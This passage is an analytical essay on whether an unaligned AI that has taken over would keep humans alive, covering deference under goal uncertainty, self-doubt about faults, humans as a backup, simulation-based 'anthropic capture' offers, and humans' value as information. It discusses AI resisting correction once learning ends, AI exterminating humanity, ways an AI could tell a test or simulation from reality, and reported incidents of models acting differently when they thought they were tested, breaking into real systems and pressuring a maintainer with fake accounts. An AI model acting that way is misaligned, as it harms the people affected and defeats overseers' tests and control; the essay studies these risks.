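The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that the objection applies instead to a hope about avoiding a hard task. Many researchers think it is very hard to write a learning procedure that would arrive at the right values even with unlimited data, and they hoped to avoid having to by building an AI that accepted correction. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty alone cannot let them avoid it, because an AI with the wrong procedure will eventually finish learning and stop accepting correction. Christiano allowed that someone could still be optimistic if that point is a long way off.

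They disagree about whether people should worry when deference ends, but neither shows that deference would last. A commenter in the discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, who does not find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling, also grants that uncertainty about the goal matters only while there is something left to learn. Vendrov's reassurance also depends on the AI having human values as its target. Even if the monument AI finishes learning what the founders imagined, it will still be indifferent to the people who live where it wants to build.

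A good reasoner is never completely certain, so the AI might start listening again. If it had put the chance of terrified people trying to shut it down at one in a billion, and then saw this happen, it should suspect that it had overlooked something. But it would already have accounted for the small chance of such a surprise when it decided what humans were worth to it. When Rob is 99 per cent sure that Alice will like the hotel, the chance that she will correct Rob is worth only 0.005.

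### Asking people and keeping them alive

A reason to consult humans is weaker than a reason to keep humanity alive. Rob needs to ask Alice about the hotel, but the rest of her town could disappear without affecting the answer. The monument AI needs the founders, who may be a dozen people and will die within decades unless it extends their lives. Their grandchildren never imagined the monument and may know less about it than the AI does. After interviewing the founders and recording every detail of their brains, the AI could have no further use for anyone.

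The reason would cover more people if the successor's target were what humanity as a whole wants or would want after reflection. The successor might then need to watch many people live, argue and change their minds. But it would still need them only as evidence, and much of what they did would soon become predictable. The reason would last longer if the target changed with each generation, because there would always be something new to learn. That would be an odd goal for an indifferent successor, though, since it could also end its uncertainty about what living people want by killing everyone.

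An AI that actually wanted to satisfy people's preferences would soon learn, if it didn't already know, that most people want to live. Christiano thinks this preference is so obvious that realistic uncertainty about what humans want is very unlikely to lead an AI to murder everyone. Further learning would only confirm the preference. But humans would then be safe because the AI cared about what they wanted, and its uncertainty would have little to do with it.

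### What a clean record can prove

Vendrov's example of an error in the code leads to the other doubt, which is that a successor could know its goal perfectly and still have a fault that might one day stop it working or corrupt its reasoning. Even a squiggle maximiser would want to guard against this, so this doubt applies to far more successors than the doubt about goals does. Humans might be useful as a backup that could restart or repair the successor.

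A successor might hope to overcome this doubt by working for a long time without a fault. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. Suppose the successor has an unknown but constant chance of a fault each year, and at first considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n faultless years, it should estimate the chance of a fault in the next year as 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one fault in the next m years as m/(n + m + 1).

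| Faultless years so far | Chance of a fault next year | Chance of a fault in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

A track record alone never removes the successor's doubt about itself. After a century without a fault, it should think it about as likely as not that it will have one in the next century, and after a thousand years, the same is true of the next thousand. The yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of years without a fault. This is too slow to keep the total risk small, so a fault eventually becomes nearly certain, which would not happen if the risk halved every century.

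The successor's doubts about itself can last forever and still become too small to justify keeping humans. Suppose a fault would destroy 10,000 units of what the successor values, humans would have a one in ten chance of preventing the loss, and keeping them uses up 1 unit a year. If the chance of a fault in the next year is 1 in 102 after 100 faultless years, keeping humans as insurance is worth about 10 units a year (10,000 × 0.1 ÷ 102). After about 1,000 faultless years, it is worth less than the 1 unit it uses up.

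If the possible loss grew in proportion to the successor's age, the insurance value of a backup would level off instead of falling to nothing. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of a fault falls much more slowly than the value of learning did in the earlier model of waiting. Doubt alone could therefore give a growing successor a use for a backup indefinitely, as long as the backup remained as likely to succeed.

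This result depends on the successor's initial beliefs. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the successor being flawless, meaning that it can never have a fault. Suppose the successor instead starts by giving that possibility 50 per cent, and spreads the rest of its credence evenly as before. After 100 faultless years, it will be 99 per cent sure that it is flawless. After n faultless years, its estimated risk of a fault in the next year is 1/(n + 2)², so with the same stakes as before, the reason to keep humans expires after about 30 years instead of 1,000. A good track record is far more reassuring to a successor that already has some other reason to think it might be flawless.

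The successor's record also omits any faults it fails to notice. Its record would still look excellent if a fault made it miscount its squiggles. If a fault changed its goals, the altered successor might regard the change as an improvement. Doubt about such unnoticed faults matters most for human survival, because the successor could repair most other faults itself.

### Whether proof, testing or redesign could remove the doubt

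The successor could seek the extra reassurance it needs by describing its own design mathematically and trying to prove that its reasoning never leads to a false conclusion, but this method has a limit. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, cannot prove its own consistency. Even if it could, the proof would offer little reassurance, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

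Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Suppose such a system can prove that a statement P is true if P has a proof in the system. Then the system can also prove P itself. So the system cannot establish that a proof of a statement would be trustworthy unless it can prove that statement.

Löb's theorem creates a problem for an AI that wants to redesign itself. Suppose the new version will use the same mathematical system and take any action it can prove safe. Before switching over, the old version would like to prove that any action the new version proves safe really is safe. But under the theorem, it can prove this for a particular action only if it can already prove the action safe. It would have to check every decision in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a more capable version.

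Despite these limits, the successor can prove many useful things about a program, such as that the program never overwrites a certain part of its memory. It can also use a stronger formal system to prove that a weaker one is consistent, though it then has to trust the stronger one without proof. And it may be justified in being very confident in its mathematics without any proof of soundness. Mathematicians have used ordinary arithmetic for centuries, and hardly any of them expect to find a contradiction in it.

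More importantly for human survival, people cannot supply the missing proof or remove the doubt that the theorems show will remain. Gödel's theorem also applies to the formal systems human mathematicians use, and a human's assurance that the successor's mathematics is sound would add little to the successor's own confidence.

Proofs leave other gaps. A proof about a design assumes that the hardware behaves as designed, and a stray particle can flip a bit. A program can also perfectly follow a specification that is wrong. And Neth notes that even approximating the standard rule for updating on evidence is intractable in general, so a very powerful AI would probably still have to take shortcuts. It could not rule out that one of these shortcuts would eventually mislead it.

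Testing can reduce the doubt much faster than waiting. A successor could run a million copies of itself for a year in varied conditions. If their faults were independent, this would count as a million years of experience under Laplace's rule. But if all the copies shared a flaw triggered only by a rare event that never occurred in the tests, a million clean runs would be little better evidence than one. The successor would learn much more about random breakdowns than about mistakes built into its design.

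The successor could respond to such doubts by redesigning itself, but a new version has no track record, so each major change renews some of the doubt. It can still learn from its past redesigns. If redesigns were all alike and the first k had introduced no faults, Laplace's rule would give a 1/(k + 2) chance that the next one would, which is about 4.5 per cent after 20 redesigns. This is less reassuring if each redesign is more radical than the last.

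The renewed doubt might last as long as the successor kept improving itself. That could be a very long time, though it would end if the successor reached a design it saw no reason to change. And the most obvious safeguard during a redesign is a copy of the previous version, which has a track record, has the goals the successor had before the change, and would take very little storage.

### Why the backup would have to be human

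A good backup must still work when the successor fails, be able to help, and be willing to do so. Humans best meet the first condition. They evolved independently of the successor, run on different hardware, and have been around for about 300,000 years. By Laplace's rule, that record gives them about a 0.03 per cent chance of dying out in the next century, whereas a successor that has run for 100 years without a fault has a 50 per cent chance of one in the same period. The comparison overstates humans' safety, because for almost all of that time they had no technology that could destroy them and did not share the planet with a successor. But a young successor might still reasonably think that humans were more robust than it was.

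Humans' independence matters most if all the AI backups could fail together. Suppose the successor keeps three other AIs, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing to rescue it. If the failures are independent, all three will fail only once in a thousand times, and humans can add very little. Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw disables them all. The total chance of failure rises to about 1.1 per cent, and adding similar AIs could not bring it below 1 per cent. If humans would succeed half the time when the AIs could not, they would cut the chance of failure to about 0.55 per cent.

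The successor could try to get the same benefit from an AI built on different principles, with different hardware and mathematics. But the successor would design that AI, and might build any blind spot it had into its backup without noticing. The best argument for a human backup is that the successor did not design humans, so they may be able to see a mistake it would never think to look for.

Even so, the argument applies to more than humans. The successor could keep AIs that people had built before it took over, or that a rival company had built with different methods. It could breed machines by blind selection instead of designing them. It could also keep other animals and, if it could wait long enough, let another intelligent species evolve. Humans are also not entirely independent of the successor, since they built it. If its fault began with a human mistake, humans might repeat that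 mistake when they tried to repair the successor.

Humans would also become less able to help. Engineers who had built an early AI might be able to restart it or restore an old version. Humans would have much less chance of finding an error in a mind spread across many star systems, because they would understand too little of it. In the insurance example, growing stakes kept the backup worthwhile only because its chance of success stayed at one in ten. If that chance fell faster than the stakes grew, the successor's reason to preserve humanity would still expire.

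Humans' willingness to help may be the hardest condition to meet. People who found a squiggle maximiser disabled would be more likely to leave it off than to repair it, and if they did repair it, they would probably give it a different goal. A backup must also have enough power to override the successor when it fails, and humans with that power are a threat to the successor even when it is working well. An older version of the successor, or a differently built AI with the same goal, would be a much safer backup.

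The successor would also have to know when to let the humans take over. Arbital raises the question of why an AI that had considered all its evidence, including people's attempts to shut it down, would still expect its own conclusion to be wrong. It compares the belief the AI would need to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die whether you stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, because whichever city you choose will be the wrong one. The AI would likewise have to believe that any conclusion it reached would be wrong, except the conclusion that it should hand over control. A fault in its judgement might stop it from reaching that conclusion when it mattered.

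The successor could avoid relying on its own judgement by giving humans control in advance, under conditions it could not later change. Whether it would make such a self-binding commitment is a separate question. A more modest arrangement would be to leave a human colony alone on a distant planet. The colonists could not correct the successor's small errors, but they might start again if it stopped functioning altogether. They would need to be independent of its machines and information, because people who had relied on it for a thousand years might not survive its failure.

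If the successor failed, the people in such a colony could act on their own. Recordings of people could replace living humans for many other purposes, but after a failure nobody would be left to revive anyone from them. The successor might still not need a colony if it had frozen embryos, a machine to raise them, and a simple timer that it had to reset every year. The machine would start only if the successor stopped resetting the timer, so there would be no living humans unless the successor had already failed.

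## The possibility that simulators are watching

A successor may never be able to find out whether its world is a computer simulation, run by someone who wants to see how it treats people. If the simulator would reward it for sparing humanity or punish it for killing everyone, even a successor indifferent to people would have a reason to spare them for as long as it took the possibility seriously enough.

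The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considers civilisations advanced enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, with minds as conscious as the originals. He estimates that a planet-mass computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second using less than a millionth of its processing power. If 1 per cent of civilisations reach this stage, 1 per cent of those want to simulate their ancestors, and each of these runs a million simulations, about 99 per cent of all people with experiences like ours would live in simulations. So at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations reach this stage, almost none of those that reach it want to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Bostrom suggests dividing one's credence roughly evenly between the three.

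The argument assumes that if 99 per cent of people live in simulations, and you know nothing that bears on whether you do, your credence that you live in one should be 99 per cent. Bostrom compares this to a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects. If most people carry it, you should think that you probably do too, until someone sequences your genome. A successor that keeps gathering evidence about its world may likewise learn something that changes its credence.

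Bostrom also pointed out that people who might be in a simulation would have to consider whether their simulators would reward or punish them. The simulators could not be sure that they weren't simulated too, so even the inhabitants of base reality might have a selfish reason to behave well.

### Using the argument on an AI

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the use of this idea on AIs to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on an internet forum in 2007. Nelson imagined one future in which people build a friendly AI and another in which they accidentally build a rogue AI that is about to destroy humanity. He publicly promised that in the friendly future he would have a copy of the rogue AI run in a simulation and switched off if it attacked the simulated humans. A rogue AI that had read the promise could not tell whether it was the original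 or the copy, so it might hold back in either case. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses the idea under the name "anthropic capture".

Turchin worries that a rogue AI would not believe Nelson, because it might doubt that anyone would ever build the friendly AI, so he points to other possible testers. A friendly AI anywhere in the universe might run such simulations, and an AI designing a new version of itself would want to see how the new version treated its maker. He puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation at 50 per cent, the chance that the simulation is testing its behaviour at 10 per cent, and the chance that the test is mainly about violence towards its makers also at 10 per cent. Multiplied together, these give 0.5 per cent, which he regards as a minimum. Since he expects kindness to humans to take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, he concludes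 that the AI would gain at least 5,000 times the resources it used.

That comparison assumes that an AI loses as much by being switched off in a simulation as by losing everything in base reality. Donald Hobson, who commented on an early draft of Turchin's letter, objected that an AI that values only base reality has nothing to lose in a simulation. Nothing it does there matters to it, so it should act as though its world were real, even if it thinks that unlikely. Nelson's example avoids the objection because his rogue AI only wants to finish a calculation, and the answer is the same in a simulation as in base reality. A paperclip maximiser might not count simulated paperclips, in which case simulators would have to offer it something outside the simulation to influence it.

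### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi proposes such an offer. If humans align a superintelligence and spread through the universe, they would spend a small part of their wealth on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators would watch what it does. The AI should stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. It should also bind itself to these terms before it learns much more. If it complies, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, it would get at most a server to run on.

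For a paperclip maximiser, the choice looks like this:

| | In base reality | In one of these simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Spare humanity | Loses 1 planet | Gains 10 planets |
| Kill everyone | Loses nothing | Gains nothing |

If p is the AI's credence that it is in such a simulation, sparing humanity gains it 10p planets on average and loses it 1 − p. It should therefore spare people if 10p > 1 − p, which holds when p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. At a credence of 90 per cent, its expected net gain is 8.9 planets.

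The AI could own most of a universe in base reality and only ten planets in a simulation, but this difference is not a good reason for it to ignore simulations. In base reality, it gets nearly all of the universe whether or not it spares the Earth, so its choice affects only one planet. The ten planets at stake in a simulation can outweigh that one.

The number ten is arbitrary. In general, the credence has to exceed the loss from sparing humanity divided by the sum of that loss and the reward. Turchin's 0.5 per cent would be far too low for a reward of ten planets, but just enough for 200. The AI may also lose much more than a planet, because leaving people alone might delay its first space probes. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi replies that this is at most a hundred-millionth of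 what the AI could reach, so successful humans would have enough to promise more than the AI expected to lose.

MIRI researcher Nate Soares wrote two essays in 2022 against hopes of this kind. In the one about decision theory, he argues mainly against the hope that an AI would give up a large share of the universe, such as half, in return for something worth less. Matolcsi agrees that no AI would take such a deal, so he asks for one planet and offers ten in return.

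Whether the AI's credence starts above the threshold depends partly on how often civilisations like ours succeed. Suppose that 1 in 100 does, and that an unaligned AI takes over in the other 99. If each successful civilisation runs about 900 simulations of a takeover, nine out of ten AIs in this position are in a simulation. If only one civilisation in a million succeeds, each successful one would have to run about nine million simulations to produce the same proportion.

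Soares suspects that humanity's success or failure is already almost settled. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes, he supposes that success would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses. Only about one branch of the quantum multiverse in 4 × 10²² would then contain survivors, and everything they owned would barely be enough to buy the other branches a single star, if that. Matolcsi answers that the simulators could come from any society broadly like ours, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago. He is probably right that this makes the chance of success less tiny. But the AI can investigate this too. If it studied history and concluded that such societies almost always fail, its credence that simulators are watching would drop before it had explored any of space.

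The AI also has to believe that the survivors would keep their promise. Matolcsi worries that once he was safe he might no longer want to give up ten planets, so he is trying to commit himself now. A commenter under his post replied that an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi thinks the adult would usually keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of it on toys. If the AI thought the simulators had an even chance of breaking their promise, the expected reward would fall to five planets and the threshold would rise to 1/6, which is still far below 90 per cent.

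### How the reason expires

Matolcsi grants that as the AI spreads through space, it will become more confident that it is in base reality, because simulators would be less likely to simulate so large a world.

A successor with a credence of 90 per cent that it is in a simulation has odds of 9 to 1 in favour. The threshold of 1/11 means odds of 1 to 10, so the successor would reach it after seeing evidence that favours base reality by a factor of 90. Suppose that larger simulations are rarer because they use more computing power, so that only half of the simulations that cover a given region also cover one twice as large. Each time the successor doubles the region it has explored, it rules out half of the remaining simulations, and the odds that it is in a simulation halve.

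| Doublings of the explored region | Credence in being in a simulation | Expected gain from sparing humanity (planets) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8.9 |
| 1 | 82% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 53% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 36% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 22% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 12% | 0.4 |
| 7 | 7% | −0.3 |

The reason to spare humanity expires at the seventh doubling. If the successor starts with a region that reaches to Neptune, and each doubling doubles its reach, it will by then be only about a seventieth of the way to the nearest star. If it started with odds of a million to one in favour of a simulation, the reason would expire at the 24th doubling, with the successor still within 8,000 light-years of the sun. Making the reward a thousand times larger adds only about ten doublings.

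The factor of two is an assumption, and it may be too high for a successor that only observes. Bostrom points out that simulators can leave out the inside of the Earth and simulate distant stars only roughly, as long as they add detail to whatever someone is about to examine. Computers are harder to fake, because they turn many unseen steps into results that their users can check. An advanced civilisation could easily simulate today's computers. But if a successor turned whole planets into computers, its simulators would have to match all that computing or find a shortcut.

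A successor that has spared humanity and is still waiting for its ten planets would also have some evidence that Matolcsi's simulators don't exist, because they step in once they are satisfied. If half of the remaining simulations ended each year, its odds of being in one would fall by a factor of 90 in less than seven years. More patient simulators could keep it uncertain for longer, but only by running the simulation for longer. Bostrom also suggests that simulators might shut a simulation down when its inhabitants were about to become very advanced, to save the computing power needed to simulate them. A successor that passed that stage unharmed would have another reason to think its world was real.

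Good's theorem would support investigating all this before deciding anything if doing so carried no penalty, but Matolcsi's simulators would withhold the reward from an AI that tested too early whether it was in a simulation. Suppose the successor's credence that it is in a simulation is 90 per cent. Testing would save it one planet in the one case out of ten where its world is real, but getting caught would forfeit ten planets in the other nine. The test is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 1 per cent. The successor may therefore avoid looking for the evidence at first, but it will come across much of it later just by expanding.

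A small group of people might survive longer than humanity as a whole. Matolcsi would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left only some humans alive and free. Suppose a small colony takes up a hundredth of a planet. In the example above, the successor would prefer the colony to the full population from the seventh doubling, and would keep the colony until the eleventh.

The reason also lasts longer for a successor with modest goals. Matolcsi considers an AI that cares only about its own survival, which one more planet would hardly affect. His simulators would give such an AI a 50 per cent chance of survival if it spared people and at most 25 per cent if it harmed them unnecessarily. If giving up the Earth would lower its chance of survival in base reality by one in a billion, it should spare people as long as its credence that it is in a simulation is above about four in a billion.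 On the same assumptions, its credence stays above that level for 31 doublings, or about a million light-years.

### Whether a successor could ever be sure

Some AI researchers hope to exploit the same doubt without waiting for a galactic civilisation. They would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it could never be sure it had reached the real world. Soares's other 2022 essay argues the AI would be sure, and *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument. The real world is large enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI uses. Its laws of physics are simple, unlike the rules of a video game. If the AI made some brilliant trades on the stock market, humans might make a billion trades in response within a day, which its makers could not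 convincingly fake. The AI could also use the computers around it to find the prime factors of an enormous number, which is very hard to do but easy to check.

Existing models can often tell that they are in a test, though they also mistake reality for one. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the evaluator METR, which found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach accordingly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation but mistakenly connected them to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting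 incident* (2026). In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Matolcsi's argument requires an AI to become more careful when it thinks it may be in a simulation, but these models seem to have used that thought as an excuse. The results are still very weak evidence about how a successor would treat humanity, because the models were trying to finish a task in what they took for an exercise and nobody had offered them anything for holding back.

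Soares's tests would probably expose a simulation run by human developers on present-day computers. Matolcsi accepts this, but his simulators would own much of a universe, and they would only have to fool a young AI. If their computer simulations were not convincing enough, they could set aside real planets, let life evolve there, and surround each one with false stars. They could also tamper with the AI's senses and perhaps its thinking. Bostrom imagines simulators who edit the mind of anyone who notices a flaw, or rewind the simulation a few seconds and try again. Turchin suggests that simulators could make a young AI believe it was already the size of a galaxy, to see whether it stayed kind once it felt safe. He also recommends nesting simulations and choosing the number of layers at random, so that an AI that broke out of one would not know whether it was still inside another.

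The outer world may also be far larger than the successor's own, or have different physics. The people running the simulation might then easily have enough computing power for a universe that seemed far too demanding to simulate.

If some simulations are impossible to detect, the successor's credence that it is in a simulation will not fall to zero. Suppose again that it starts with a credence of 90 per cent that it is in a simulation and 10 per cent that it is in base reality. Exploration eventually rules out every detectable simulation, leaving only the undetectable ones and base reality as possibilities.

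| Initial credence in an undetectable simulation | Credence after learning everything it can |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% |

The middle row ends at the threshold of 1/11. So if a successor initially thought there was more than a 1 per cent chance that it was in an undetectable simulation run by people like Matolcsi, no discovery could remove its reason to spare humanity. If it started below 1 per cent, its reason would expire as before.

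Soares would expect the figure to be low. He accepts that some copies of him probably exist in simulations, but thinks they matter little compared with the copies that exist in ordinary physics. Bostrom's argument also relies on what we have learned about computers and physics. A successor that suspected someone had forged its evidence would have less reason to trust any of that, and so less reason to believe in the simulators, though it could not rule them out. Still, 1 per cent is a low threshold for an agent that started at 90, and neither side has shown that a successor's credence would have to be lower.

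### What the simulators would have to want

Even permanent doubt about whether it is in a simulation protects humans only if the successor expects its simulators to favour sparing them. Soares sees no particular reason to expect this, since the simulators might just as well reward an AI for being good at pursuing its own goals. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that an alien running the simulation might be upset if the AI spared the humans.

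The successor could have reason to spare humanity even if it doesn't think most simulators are friendly. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that it is in a simulation. Some simulators would give it ten planets for sparing humanity, some would give it ten for killing everyone, and the rest don't care. The successor should spare people if the friendly share exceeds the hostile share by more than about 1.1 percentage points. If its confidence later fell to 50 per cent, the gap would have to be more than 10 points.

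Matolcsi makes a fair argument that simulators are more likely to reward an AI for sparing humanity than for destroying it. Descendants of humans are obvious candidates to simulate the Earth just before an AI takes over, and they would have at least as good a reason to as an unaligned AI. The AI can also read his post and others like it, which are evidence that some people intend to run these simulations. It is much harder to think of anyone who would reward an AI for exterminating its makers. But Matolcsi allows that the AI might discover so many other reasons to simulate the Earth that it no longer had any idea what its simulators wanted.

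An unaligned AI could also run simulations of its own. One commenter under the post imagines an AI that has wiped out humanity and then simulates its own youth many times, using as few resources as possible. A young AI would then be more likely to be in one of these simulations, where it would get nothing for sparing anyone. If humans had only a small chance of winning, they would control far fewer resources than the AI across all the possible outcomes, and it could easily put more into simulations than they could. The same commenter doubts that this contest would matter to an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible across all the outcomes. Such an AI would care only about how likely humans had been to win and how much they would give it if they did. If their chance of winning was small enough, they might be able to secure only one year of survival for humanity instead of a billion.

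Soares expects a capable AI to ignore threats as a matter of policy, because an AI known to give in to them would attract more. This would be a further problem for simulators who relied on punishment. Nelson promised to switch the rogue AI off, and Turchin asks future friendly AIs to punish rogue ones. Matolcsi avoids the problem by offering rewards, and he wants even an AI that refuses to cooperate to end up glad that it existed.

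A successor might also refuse to act on any speculation about simulators. If Anyone Builds It compares the case for pleasing them to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is so great, and doubts that any such idea is plausible enough to make a superintelligence spare humanity. Turchin replies that the chance of being in a simulation is not small. That is a good answer while the successor's credence is 90 per cent, or even 10, since an agent that ignored risks of that size would do badly, but it weakens greatly once the successor has explored a galaxy and its credence has fallen to one in a billion. The simulators would then have to offer about a billion planets to make up for the loss of one, and an agent with a policy of ignoring tiny chances of huge rewards would reject the offer.

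## What humans know and what they can do

Simulators, if they exist, would protect people for their own reasons. A successor might also spare people for their knowledge or their work, and it can investigate both far more easily than it can find out who, if anyone, is simulating it.

Economists distinguish a stock, the amount that exists at one moment, from a flow, the amount that arrives over time. The stock of human information is everything people already know and everything recorded in their bodies, brains, languages and history. An AI successor needs to copy it only once. The flow is the new information people will produce through their future behaviour, inventions, quarrels and art. Getting it requires living people or a very good imitation of them.

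### Copying the stock

The stock of information is small by a successor's standards. A human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. Turchin estimates that a space base for a small group of living people would weigh several thousand tons or less, and he allows a few milligrams for a recording. At the upper end of his estimate, the base would weigh about a trillion times as much as the recording, so a successor that needed only the information would keep the recording instead of the people.

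Some human knowledge and skill would take a long time to copy. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain how she knows. The successor might have to watch her work for months to learn this skill, but it would have to do so only once.

Turchin suggests keeping the Earth too. It may be one of the most unusual planets in the universe, and he thinks an AI should preserve all information because nobody knows which information will matter for its long-term survival. But the same reasoning would require the AI to preserve every crater on Mars, since each records something that might matter one day, and an AI that preserved all information could never build anything.

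### What living people would add

The best argument that humans would keep providing useful information concerns aliens. A successor that expects to meet other civilisations has a reason to learn what they may be like, and humans are its only example of a species that built an AI. Some people therefore expect many kinds of superintelligence, including ones without human values, to go on studying humans for billions of years.

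Even if humans were an inexhaustible subject, studying them would still have to be the best use of the successor's resources. To learn about aliens, it could instead study the history of AIs, which exist anyway, study other animals, or design new forms of life to test a particular idea. It could also simulate humans, or raise small groups of them under different conditions, whereas real history has happened only once.

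Defenders of the idea reply that studying other animals would not show the most interesting part, how a species came to build the machines that replaced it. But by the time a successor exists, this will already have happened, so it belongs to the stock of existing knowledge, and surviving humans could not repeat it.

A simple model shows how quickly the study of one species runs into its limits. Suppose the successor wants to predict some trait of an alien civilisation, such as how readily it goes to war. Species vary in this trait with a variance of 1, and after n years of study the successor's remaining uncertainty about humans has a variance of 1/n. If humans are its only guide to what is typical, the expected squared error of its prediction is

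2 + 1/n

The error includes 1 because the aliens may be unusual, another 1 because humans may be unusual, and an amount for what the successor still doesn't know about humans. It falls from 3 after one year to 2.1 after ten and 2.01 after a hundred. Further study of humans, however long it lasted, could then remove only another 0.01, while a thorough study of a second, unrelated species would reduce the error to about 1.5. After a century, the successor would therefore do far better to look for another intelligent species, or to let one evolve, than to keep studying people. Once it had met a few alien civilisations, it would learn even less about the next one from humans.

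In the model, human nature is fixed, but culture keeps changing, and nobody could work out the songs or politics of the year 3000 from today's records. Humans would therefore always be a source of new information. However, a successor would need to predict human politics mainly if there were still humans to deal with. If it killed everyone, it would lose this information but would also have much less need for it.

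### A few thousand people or a free society

Even if the successor needs living people, it may not need many of them. Zoologists can learn about pandas from a small population. A few thousand people could sustain a healthy population, and a random sample of 2,500 is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about two percentage points. Including the other eight billion would make the estimate more precise, but the successor would rarely need that precision. It might keep the few thousand in a sealed habitat in space, where they could not threaten it.

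The counter-reply is that some information exists only in a large, free society. A colony of 5,000 has no stock exchange, great cities or rival states. If one person in a million has some exceptional talent, there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that anyone in the colony has it. People who know they are captives also behave differently from free people. A successor that wanted to know how civilisations grow, fight and collapse would therefore learn little from the colony.

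This is a good objection to the colony, but it protects humanity less than it seems to. The stock already includes thousands of years of records about large, free societies. A society under a successor would also be only partly free, because the successor would presumably stop it from building a rival AI. And a successor that preserved humanity to study war and collapse would have a reason to let people suffer both.

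### The value of one more species

Economists have tried to measure how much one more example is worth when there are already many. In 1996 David Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid published *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, which estimates what drug companies should pay to save one more plant species. For any given drug, an extra species matters only if it contains the right compound and no other species does. If there are n other species, and each has a chance p of containing the compound, the extra species is worth

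(λ/r) × (pR − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ

Here R is what a successful drug earns, c is the price of testing a species, λ is the number of new drugs that companies look for each year, and r is the interest rate. The last factor is the chance that all the other species fail. The economists assumed 250,000 species, earnings of $450 million, tests at $3,600 each, about ten and a half searches a year and an interest rate of 10 per cent. The formula then gives these values:

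| Chance that a species has the compound | Value of one more species |
|---|---|
| 8 in a million or less | nothing |
| 10 in a million | $7,800 |
| 12 in a million | $9,400 |
| 40 in a million | $70 |
| 100 in a million | less than a cent |

If the compound is very rare, the extra species almost certainly lacks it, and testing doesn't pay. If the compound is fairly common, another species will have it, so the extra one adds little. The extra species has substantial value only in a narrow range between the two, and never more than about $9,400.

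Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small replied in 2000, in *Valuing Research Leads*, that companies use what botanists and ecologists know to test the most promising plants first, rather than testing at random, which makes those plants much more valuable than average. For western Ecuador, the richest area in both papers, Rausser and Small estimated a research value of about $9,000 a hectare, compared with Simpson, Sedjo and Reid's estimate of about $20. Christopher Costello and Michael Ward later traced most of this gap to the numbers the two teams had assumed rather than to the order of the search. They concluded that drug research was unlikely to pay for much conservation.

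Humans are more like one of Rausser and Small's promising plants than a plant picked at random, since no other known species has built a computer. A young successor should therefore value them more than the 1996 estimate suggests. But researchers test the most promising lead first, and once they have tested it, its only remaining value is what they found. The earlier argument also applies within humanity, because the successor could learn most of what the eighth billion people have to offer by studying the first billion.

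### The last stocks of smallpox

After smallpox was eradicated, people faced a similar choice about what to do with the remaining virus, which was dangerous to them but might still be worth studying. Their decisions are not evidence of what an AI would do, but they illustrate how reasons to delay destruction can end and new ones can replace them.

The World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed the eradication of smallpox in 1980. The number of laboratories holding the virus fell from 75 in 1975 to two in 1984, in Atlanta and Moscow, as the others gave up or destroyed their samples. According to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, a WHO committee noted in 1986 that scientists could clone the virus's genes into bacteria and study those instead. They could then destroy the virus and still keep much of its genetic information.

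WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) describes what happened next. The committee chose 31 December 1993 as the date for destroying the virus, but the date passed after scientists raised concerns about research and public health. The committee then proposed 30 June 1995, and WHO's Executive Board put off the discussion. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, recommended 30 June 1999, subject to a final decision. Of the 79 states that answered a survey in 1998, 74 were for destruction and one was against. But only five of the nine committee members wanted to meet the deadline. Two wanted to destroy the virus eventually and review the question in five years, and two wanted to keep it because it might lead to discoveries nobody could foresee.

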